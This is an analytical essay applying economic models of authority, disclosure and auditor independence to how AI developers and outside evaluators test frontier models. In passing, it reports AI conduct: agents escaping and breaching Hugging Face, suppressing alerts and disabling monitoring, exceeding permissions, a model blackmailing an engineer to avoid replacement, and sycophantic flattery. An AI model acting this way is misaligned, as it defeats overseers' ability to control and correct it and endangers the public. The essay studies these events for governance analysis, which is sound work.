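In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who lacks information usually accepts her subordinate's recommendation, so the subordinate has real authority.

Suppose a board committee learns enough to form its own view in a share *E* of cases, and the safety staff do so, independently, in a share *e*. The staff investigate partly because they hope the company will follow their advice, so they try less hard when the committee is likely to decide without them. Let *e* = 0.8(1 − *E*). If *E* is 10%, *e* is 72%, and at least one of the two groups understands the risk in about 75% of cases. If the committee hires experts and *E* rises to 50%, *e* falls to 40%, and at least one group understands the risk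 in only 70% of cases. The committee relies less on others, but the company as a whole may be less well informed. This effect would be weaker if testers investigated out of a sense of duty.

Companies' policies describe the formal authority. The entries below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and its later agreements with two state attorneys general, version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (in effect from October 2024 until a rewrite in February 2026), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025).

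| | Who reviews the findings | Who decides | Who stands above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone he chooses | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which received the decision and the evidence before a release |
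| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and compliance councils | The same councils approve the response to a warning | Board of the parent company, Alphabet |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was the executive in charge of applying the company's scaling policy, and staff could report breaches to him anonymously. Jared Kaplan took the post in 2024 while also serving as chief science officer, so Anthropic made one person responsible for both research and safety before OpenAI did. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of its board. Google DeepMind has a longer chain of command above it, ending with Alphabet's directors, who also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing and presumably hear about only the largest AI risks.

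OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release, and it has used that power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had delayed a model on other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

The committee's real authority is harder to judge. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, there was no public sign that the committee had any staff of its own, and its members were part-time. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the board of the for-profit company, and two recent appointees ran businesses that were major OpenAI customers. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about the messages in May or the crashed server in July. OpenAI may have given the committee more help than it has disclosed,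 but without staff, a few part-time directors would have to take most of what executives told them on trust.

The restructuring agreements require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety. This duty applies to the directors, including the chief executive, but not to the managers who brief them. If those managers still care about revenue, the duty moves the board's preferences further from theirs, and in Crawford and Sobel's model the board could then learn less from what they tell it.

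Jonas Schuett's *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) proposes that AGI labs set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and is independent of senior management. The team would continually check whether the company's risk management works. Banks and other large companies commonly have one. Schuett argued that such a team would give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to go to. Auditors could sample decisions like the one on 27 June and ask who made each one, on what evidence, and who else knew. They wouldn't need to repeat the hacking tests.

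Schuett also listed the drawbacks of an audit team. It costs money, slows the company down and depends on its members' ability and willingness to find faults, and there is little empirical evidence for its benefits. Aghion and Tirole's result suggests another risk, that testers make less effort once someone above them also checks for problems. This risk seems small if the auditors mostly make sure that the board sees the testers' findings, since testers would then have more reason to look for problems.

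### Findings that stopped a release

In-house findings sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. Kolter testified four months earlier, so this case is in addition to the two delays he described.

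The decision fits the prediction that grave findings get through. The finding also closely resembled the behaviour that had led to the breach in July, so OpenAI's executives had recently seen the harm that ignoring it could do. In the model's terms, the breach probably brought their preferences closer to the board's. The delay was also bearable because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

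Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had delayed a release before, postponing the downloadable model gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety tests. OpenAI released it the following month.

Less clear-cut findings have had less effect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas. The company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) admits that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the launch. But the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update, then withdrew it within days.

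The testers had no measurement to counter the good scores, so their warning was close to the claims that can't be checked in Crawford and Sobel's model. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch the GPT-4o update and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without a measurement. The promise gives testers more real authority, provided executives keep it for more important launches.

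### Silence in system cards

The public depends mostly on the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model, for in-house test results. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a company might publish even its bad results if it can prove them and can withhold them but can't lie about them.

Suppose an AI model's safety grade is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and everyone knows that the developer has tested it. If no developer published its grade, the public would assume the average of 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The public would then expect a silent developer to have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 would publish as well. That would lower the average among silent developers to 1.5, so developers with a 2 would publish too. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only developers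 with a 1 stay silent, and the public can infer their grade.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains why voluntary disclosure often fails to reveal bad results. Investors may not know whether a manager has any information to disclose. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the developer never ran the test. Untested models have an average grade of 3, so silence looks less damning. Developers with a 1 or a 2 now keep quiet, and the public expects a silent developer's model to have a grade of about 2.2 on average. Slightly more than half of the silent developers are hiding a bad result, but the public can't tell which ones.

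When a system card gives no result for some danger, readers can't tell whether the company skipped the test, ran it badly or disliked what it found. Companies also sometimes release a model without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

Yet developers have published some unflattering results. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model had resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a contrived scenario in which an engineer was about to replace it. OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By then OpenAI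 had less to gain from silence, since several authorities were already asking questions. Anthropic faced no such pressure in 2025. It may benefit from a reputation for candour, or its researchers may have wanted other developers to know.

Cards are often weaker on reasoning than on results. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI Companies' Eval Reports Mostly Don't Support Their Claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often reported high scores on dangerous tasks and concluded that the model was safe enough, without explaining why. Without that explanation, readers can't check the company's reasoning. In its November 2026 card for the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI did describe the five in-house tests behind its conclusion about AI self-improvement.

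A bigger gap is that a finding bad enough to stop a release may never appear in a card, because developers publish cards with releases. The cards therefore cover only models whose results somebody judged acceptable, and a reader who relied on them alone would think in-house testing always ended well. They also leave out much of what happens before a release, which is when the Hugging Face breach occurred. Not For Private Gain points out that a second OpenAI framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, applies largely to models the company offers to others. The older Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company.

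Dye's argument suggests that a developer could fix this simply by announcing in advance which tests it would run on every model. Readers would then know that it had the results, and would again take a missing one as bad news. Comparing each card with the previous one partly achieves this, because readers can ask why a test was dropped. It doesn't help with a new danger for which no earlier card had a test.

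### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers can also take a finding to outsiders themselves. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. In posts quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that his communication with METR was the reason. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking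 intellectual property, which he denied.

The three sent a letter to the board, its safety committee and other oversight groups, and published it on 8 October. They feared that how the company had described the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from disagreeing openly. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Zvi quotes a later post in which Balesni recalled asking colleagues, in the week he left, why outside auditors had to negotiate for access that Altman had already promised publicly.

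Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's 9 October statement in reply. In it, the company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for that. They agreed with the researchers that developers should preserve the ability to monitor their models.

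Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI hasn't described the breach of trust, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. As in Dye's model, an employer could give that reason whether its evidence was strong or weak. The researchers know what they shared, but they may not know everything the investigators found.

The effect on the remaining staff depends more on what they believe than on who is right. Suppose a tester has shares and future pay worth $2 million, and thinks that a frank conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 3% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss from the conversation is $60,000, which would outweigh the $50,000 reward for reporting in the earlier example. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it would lose little by writing a precise rule about what staff may share and with whom, and the rule would reassure everyone who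 follows it.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face breach was the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

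The state alleges that in the weeks before the breach OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that AI agents had escaped. If executives knew of the signs and preferred to keep testing, better reporting wouldn't have changed the outcome. If the signs never got past the staff who saw them, the executives may have had no decision to make. The May and June episodes look more like the second case, because the team that saw the messages didn't understand them, and the staff who looked into the activity in June advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. But a company's culture can affect what junior staff think is worth escalating, and people who expect their managers to refuse a pause may not ask for one.

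OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had found. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach. Bonta's office claims that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), and says it has briefed the office several times and has found no other incident as severe.

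One in-house figure became public through the California Attorney General's complaint, which says OpenAI told the state that the company had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from trivial to serious, and without a description of each one, readers can tell little from the total about how dangerous the testing was. The total also doesn't show how many of the cases OpenAI's own staff noticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the July breach only when Hugging Face told it.

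The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation, so the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants a court order changing the company's practices.

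Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side must hand over relevant documents during discovery. A company in discovery can't keep quiet in the way Dye described, though a settlement before trial could leave much of the material private. Discovery could also make in-house reporting worse. Managers who expect a court to read their records may put fewer doubts in writing, and the board would then see fewer of them too.

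## Who chooses and pays outside evaluators

A developer can dismiss its own testers, as OpenAI did in October 2026. It can't dismiss an outside evaluator's staff, but it can choose a different evaluator next time. An evaluator is therefore independent only to the extent that it can report unwelcome findings without losing much in fees, access to models or other business. Financial auditors have the same problem, because the companies they audit in effect choose and pay them.

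### The price of an adverse report

Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) defines the quality of an audit as the chance that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Discovery depends mostly on skill. Independence is the chance that an auditor who has found a problem will report it.

DeAngelo argued that an auditor loses future profits when a client leaves. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company keeps its books. In later years the auditor can do the work for less than a newcomer could, so it can charge a little more than its costs. An evaluator that has built test software around one developer's models is in a similar position.

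Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can do something dangerous, and the developer would rather not see this in print. Let *V* be the profit the evaluator expects from future work for this developer, and *p* the chance that an adverse report costs it that work. If it hides the finding, there is a chance *q* that someone finds out, and it then pays a penalty *D*. It loses less by reporting than by hiding if

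*pV* < *qD*

Suppose the client is worth $10 million in future fees after costs, and reporting carries a 30% chance of losing it. Concealment has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would bring a $20 million penalty. Reporting then costs the evaluator $3 million on average and concealment costs it $1 million, so an evaluator that cared only about money would conceal. It would report instead if the penalty exceeded $60 million, the chance of discovery exceeded 15%, or the chance of losing the client fell below 10%.

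*V* includes only profit. If the evaluator spent $8 million to earn the same $10 million in fees, the client would be worth $2 million to it. Reporting would then cost it $600,000 on average, so it would report. Generous fees can therefore make an evaluator less independent than fees that barely cover its costs.

DeAngelo's main conclusion was that large auditors are more independent, because they have other clients who may leave if the auditor is caught hiding something. The table adds other clients to the example, each worth $10 million, and assumes they all leave if the concealment comes out.

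| Other clients | Expected loss from reporting ($ million) | Expected loss from hiding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 5.5 |

Honesty is in the evaluator's financial interest only if it has at least five other clients. An accounting firm can easily find that many, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an evaluator that worked for four of them would have too few clients.

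DeAngelo's argument also assumes that the other clients want an honest auditor, but they may prefer a lenient one. Each extra client adds $500,000 to the expected loss from hiding the finding. If each also had a 10% chance of leaving an evaluator that had embarrassed a rival developer, each would add $1 million to the expected loss from reporting. More clients would then make the evaluator less independent.

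The chance of discovery, *q*, depends on what the evaluator tested. Once a developer releases a model, anyone can test it, so an evaluator that played down a dangerous ability risks being contradicted within weeks. Outsiders can't repeat an embedded evaluator's work on training records or on models that only the developer's staff use. In those cases *q* is probably much lower than 5%, especially if the evaluator stopped looking or chose mild wording rather than lied.

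### Shopping for opinions

A developer can also get a flattering report when all the evaluators are honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed how in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), which models companies that sell bonds. In the model, a company asks several credit-rating agencies for ratings and publishes the best one. Each agency is as likely to be too harsh as too generous, but the published rating is too generous on average because the company chose the most favorable one.

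If evaluators' errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, publishing the better of two assessments inflates the score by *σ*/√π on average, or about 0.56*σ*. This is half the expected gap between the two scores, because the better score equals their average, which is unbiased, plus half the gap. The bias rises to 0.85*σ* for the best of three assessments and 1.16*σ* for the best of five. If a model deserves a safety score of 60 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer that publishes the best of five assessments will report a score of about 72 on average.

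Because the bias grows with *σ*, shopping helps a seller most when its product is hard to judge. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings became inflated as securities grew more complex. AI models are also hard to judge, and a score can change a lot with the tester's effort.

Readers who knew that five evaluators had tested the model could correct for the bias. Shopping for a favorable evaluator therefore works only if some readers don't know about the unpublished assessments or don't take them into account.

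Something similar has happened on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard deviations too high. Some versions were presumably better than others, so the real bias would have been smaller.

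There is less evidence of developers shopping for favorable results in safety testing. OpenAI and two outside evaluators each ran biology tests on GPT-6.2 Astra and reached different conclusions, and all three sets of results became public. But OpenAI's standard terms require evaluators to get its approval before publishing, and outsiders cannot tell how many assessments were never published.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, adds agencies that knowingly inflate their ratings. An agency compares the fee it can earn today with the future profits it would lose if caught. Suppose a developer will pay $1.5 million for a favourable report on a dangerous model, and there is a 5% chance that the truth comes out. A sole evaluator with $40 million of future profits has an expected loss of $2 million, so it refuses. If two evaluators split the market,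 each has $20 million at stake and an expected loss of only $1 million, so either would accept.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro concluded that competition between agencies can make ratings worse, partly for this reason and partly because it gives companies more opinions to choose from. They also expected ratings to be more inflated in booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and failures are less likely to expose a bad rating.

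OpenAI plans to work with "multiple independent third parties", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On this theory, several evaluators could each be weaker as a result, but a second evaluator might also catch the first one's mistakes. If the added scrutiny doubled the chance of exposure to 10%, each evaluator in the example would again risk $2 million and refuse the money.

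### The record of the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

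The change in who paid S&P is the most likely cause of its higher ratings in 1974, though it might have changed its methods for some other reason. The ratings rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, which S&P had the most to gain from rating generously.

Competition seems to have had the effect that Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro predicted. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

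The best-known failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), bundles of debt that banks divided into safer and riskier slices before the financial crisis of 2008. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They found that a leading rating agency often gave its top rating, AAA, to larger slices than its own main model supported. Before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for the next grade down. The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments to their AAA slices were later downgraded the most.

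It is less clear that banks were shopping for ratings. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson found that CDO slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating. If banks had been shopping, the slices with one AAA rating should have been riskier, because the second agency might have refused to give them the same rating. Each agency had apparently relaxed its judgements to match its rival when the rival was more lenient.

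The difference matters for AI testing because the two problems need different remedies. Publishing every assessment would stop a developer from shopping for a favorable one, but it wouldn't help if all the evaluators had softened their conclusions to keep the client.

An evaluator's staff may also want to work for the developer one day. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who left a rating agency for a company they rated had inflated that company's ratings before they moved, but not those of other companies. AI evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool of researchers, and developers usually pay more.

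Credit ratings may be too favorable a comparison for AI testing, because mistakes in ratings are easier to discover. Investors can see which bonds default, so they eventually learn which ratings were wrong. A dangerous AI model may never cause an accident, and if it does, people may not trace the accident back to a weak evaluation.

### Fees, credits and side business

Financial ties to developers vary widely among evaluators of AI models. The table draws on METR's account of its funding, MINT Research's newsletter, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit launched in January 2026. Goodfire makes software for analysing what happens inside an AI model.

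| Evaluator | Money from developers | Other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Accepts none | Free model use and access |
| AVERI | Accepts no cash from frontier developers or their executives | Free model use from six companies |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic pays for its embedded work | Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic |
| Goodfire | Wants to sell its technology to several developers | $1 million investment from Anthropic; takeover talks with OpenAI |

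OpenAI offers every assessor money, free model use or both, and promises that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct financial incentive to report good news. But *V* in DeAngelo's inequality is the profit from future contracts, and OpenAI still decides who gets those. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the same point to CNBC (2026) about an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

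Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, directly for its embedded evaluation. Accenture has much more than that fee at stake. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. If Faculty's contract were worth $10 million in profit and Accenture's other business with Anthropic were worth $200 million, a 2% chance of losing that other business over a harsh report would add an expected $4 million to the $3 million cost of reporting.

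A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. This rule would exclude some of the signatories' competitors, but it also follows directly from the inequality. Anthropic chose to pay evaluators directly because the work was urgent, and it wants pooled or government funding in the long run.

Companies that sell products to developers might gain from finding a problem that their product solves, and lose from criticising a potential customer. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, has products to sell, as does Goodfire. This kind of business can grow quickly. The leaderboard company LMArena (2026) sells evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks, and its sales reached an annual rate of more than $30 million within four months. However, LMArena measures what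 users like, and a low rank harms a developer less than a finding that its model is dangerous.

### The talks about buying Goodfire

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, the largest sum in any of these relationships, but never paid it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026 as they tried to understand why OpenAI's AI agents had caused security breaches.

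According to IT之家's summary of that report, unnamed people familiar with the talks said a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or making some other commercial arrangement. The two companies didn't reach a deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. "Bid" is therefore probably too strong a word for what happened.

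On 16 November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its first four embedded evaluators. Goodfire had raised money in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion, so a sale at $5 billion would bring its owners $3.75 billion more than that valuation. If a harsh report made such a sale one percentage point less likely, it would cost them $37.5 million on average, far more than any fee in the earlier examples or Anthropic's $1 million stake.

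The conflict of interest is less worrying in Goodfire's case because its researchers will analyse models during training mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who presumably want to know what is going wrong. OpenAI is mostly paying for their expertise. The conflict would matter more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work to persuade outsiders that a model was safe.

### METR's donors

METR relies on donations. In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The increase may be smaller than it looks, since commitments can cover several years. In October 2024, for instance, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single source, more than METR received that year.

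METR's rules on donors have become stricter. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, once said METR was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. Many of those employees own shares in the companies METR assesses, so the old rule would have left it open to influence from people with a financial stake in those companies.

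Donors also have preferences about what evaluators find. METR's donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which both support work on catastrophic risks. A finding of little danger might disappoint some donors as much as a finding of grave danger would disappoint a developer, so METR could have a reason to exaggerate the risks. But its record suggests that it doesn't simply supply alarming results. For example, one of its best-known experiments found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

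More money hasn't solved METR's staffing problem. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees, by CNBC's count, and Barnes has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Barnes said earlier that METR needs people who could otherwise work for the developers; donations let it offer them higher pay. Its researchers could still move to a developer later, as the analysts in the credit-rating study did.

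### AVERI's unpaid test of a Google model

In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, without payment. Outside testers usually send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them and train future models to answer them well. Testers could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but that requires the model's weights, which developers almost never share.

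AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Both first approved the code that would run there. Google then supplied the encrypted weights, and AVERI supplied encrypted questions from an unused reserve kept by MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI tests. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions.

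AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would stay hidden from it. It also had to trust Google to some extent, because Google's own services verified the enclave. The technical report puts the extra computing overhead at less than 5% and names legal agreements and code review as the main expense.

A test like this stops a developer from preparing for the questions, but it doesn't make the evaluator independent, because Google still decided whether to take part. AVERI also gave its results to Google in confidence, and the public never saw a safety score for the model, so AVERI didn't have to choose between Google's goodwill and an honest public verdict in this pilot.

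Miles Brundage, AVERI's director and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, doesn't claim that refusing cash fully solves the problem. He has suggested pooled industry funding for audits on a larger scale, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor.

### Access in place of fees

Refusing a developer's money takes fees out of *V* but doesn't reduce *V* to zero. A nonprofit might get free model use worth $2 million from one developer and attract $8 million in donations because it can study that developer's models before anyone else. It would lose both if it lost access, so continued access is worth $10 million, and a 0.3 chance of losing it costs $3 million on average, the same as in the example with fees.

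Control over access may give a developer more power over an evaluator than fees do. An evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another, but only the developer can provide an early version of its next model. Withdrawing access can also attract less attention than cancelling a contract, because the developer can say there isn't enough time for outside testing before the next release.

Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's need for strong working relationships with companies affected its decisions. METR offered participants a "silent exit option" and set a relatively high bar for contesting the redactions they requested. If a company can leave unnoticed when an assessment goes badly, readers see only the companies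 that stayed, which creates the same bias as shopping for ratings.

A ban on payment would also leave personal ties in place. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, pointing out that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with ties that close to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

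Refusing payment still removes one reason to stay quiet, though it leaves the others in place. If the nonprofit in the example also earned $5 million in profit from fees, the cost of an adverse report would rise from $3 million to $4.5 million.

METR's experience in 2026 suggests that developers are less quick to punish criticism than the example assumes. In March a METR researcher reported several new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in September Anthropic gave METR early access to Claude Opus 5.5. In August METR published a critical report on the Hugging Face breach, and in October it reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. In November OpenAI chose METR as an embedded evaluator and gave it two assessments to run.

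If the chance of losing access after an adverse report was below 10%, honest reporting would have been in the evaluator's interest even with the modest penalty in the example. But both companies' chief executives had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, so excluding METR would have made news. Developers are also relatively willing to hear about vulnerabilities in a monitoring system, because they can fix them. A finding that stopped a major release would be a harder test of whether an evaluator keeps its access, and METR's published reports contain no clear example of such a finding.

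### Reputation as an evaluator's main asset

Evaluators can reasonably reply that they have little to offer except their credibility, so one caught hiding a danger could lose everything, making *D* much larger than a fine. METR might lose most of its donors if it were exposed. If it stood to lose all $71 million of its recent commitments, a 5% chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of $3.55 million, more than the $3 million cost of reporting in the example. But by then it would have spent some of that money, and some donors might forgive it. If it lost only half, the expected loss would be about $1.8 million, and staying silent would again cost less than reporting.

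Some evidence from other industries suggests that evaluators can stay independent of the clients who pay them. J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis found in *Does Size Matter?* (2000) that local offices of large American accounting firms were no more lenient towards clients that supplied a larger share of their fees, and if anything were stricter. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) tested whether rating agencies delayed downgrades of corporate bonds to please the companies that paid them, and concluded that the agencies' concern for their reputation mattered more. Reputation may have been a stronger check on corporate bond ratings than on CDO ratings because ordinary corporate bonds are easier to judge.

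The obvious counterexample is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that hid the energy company Enron's debts and collapsed in 2002 because of the scandal. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument the firm should have been very independent.

A common explanation is that the whole firm's reputation was at stake, but a few people who depended on one client made the decisions. The partner in charge of a large account may lose much of his income if the client leaves, but he bears only a small part of the loss if the firm collapses. Accenture could have this problem if the people responsible for the Anthropic account had influence over Faculty's reports. In an organisation as small as METR, the careers of the people who decide what to publish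 depend mostly on its reputation. In this respect, a small evaluator may be more independent than a large one, contrary to DeAngelo's conclusion.

Evaluators also need a good reputation with developers, who want testers that keep secrets and don't cause needless trouble. METR needed donors to believe that its *Frontier Risk Report* was frank, and it needed four competing companies to give it access again. Those companies can influence a report without threatening anyone, by choosing how much access to grant and asking for passages to be removed. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the access in OpenAI's first embedded assessments too narrow.

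## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer has to agree with it on what the evaluator may look at, whom it may talk to and what it may publish. No agreement can list every file or finding that might matter. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the developer, as owner, has the right to decide about anything the agreement leaves out, unless it gives that right away. Developers and evaluators spent much of autumn 2026 bargaining over how much of that right developers would give up.

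### Testing through an interface

Outside evaluators still usually test models remotely, shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such testing on early checkpoints since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that o3's outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular), had received early checkpoints as well as candidates for the final version.

METR had less time to test o3 than an earlier model, o1, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The shared, rate-limited connections that Axios described in July 2026 further reduce how much testing fits into a short window. A rate limit caps how much text a model will process per minute. If the cap is 100,000 tokens, a hacking test with a budget of 100 million tokens takes about 17 hours.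 If four testers share that connection equally, the same test takes almost three days, so a tester with a week can run it only twice.

An evaluator that can only query a model can see what it does but not how it was trained, so the evaluator has to ask the developer. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it relied partly on its own results and the model's reasoning traces, and partly on OpenAI's claims about how it trained the model and what the model should be able to do.

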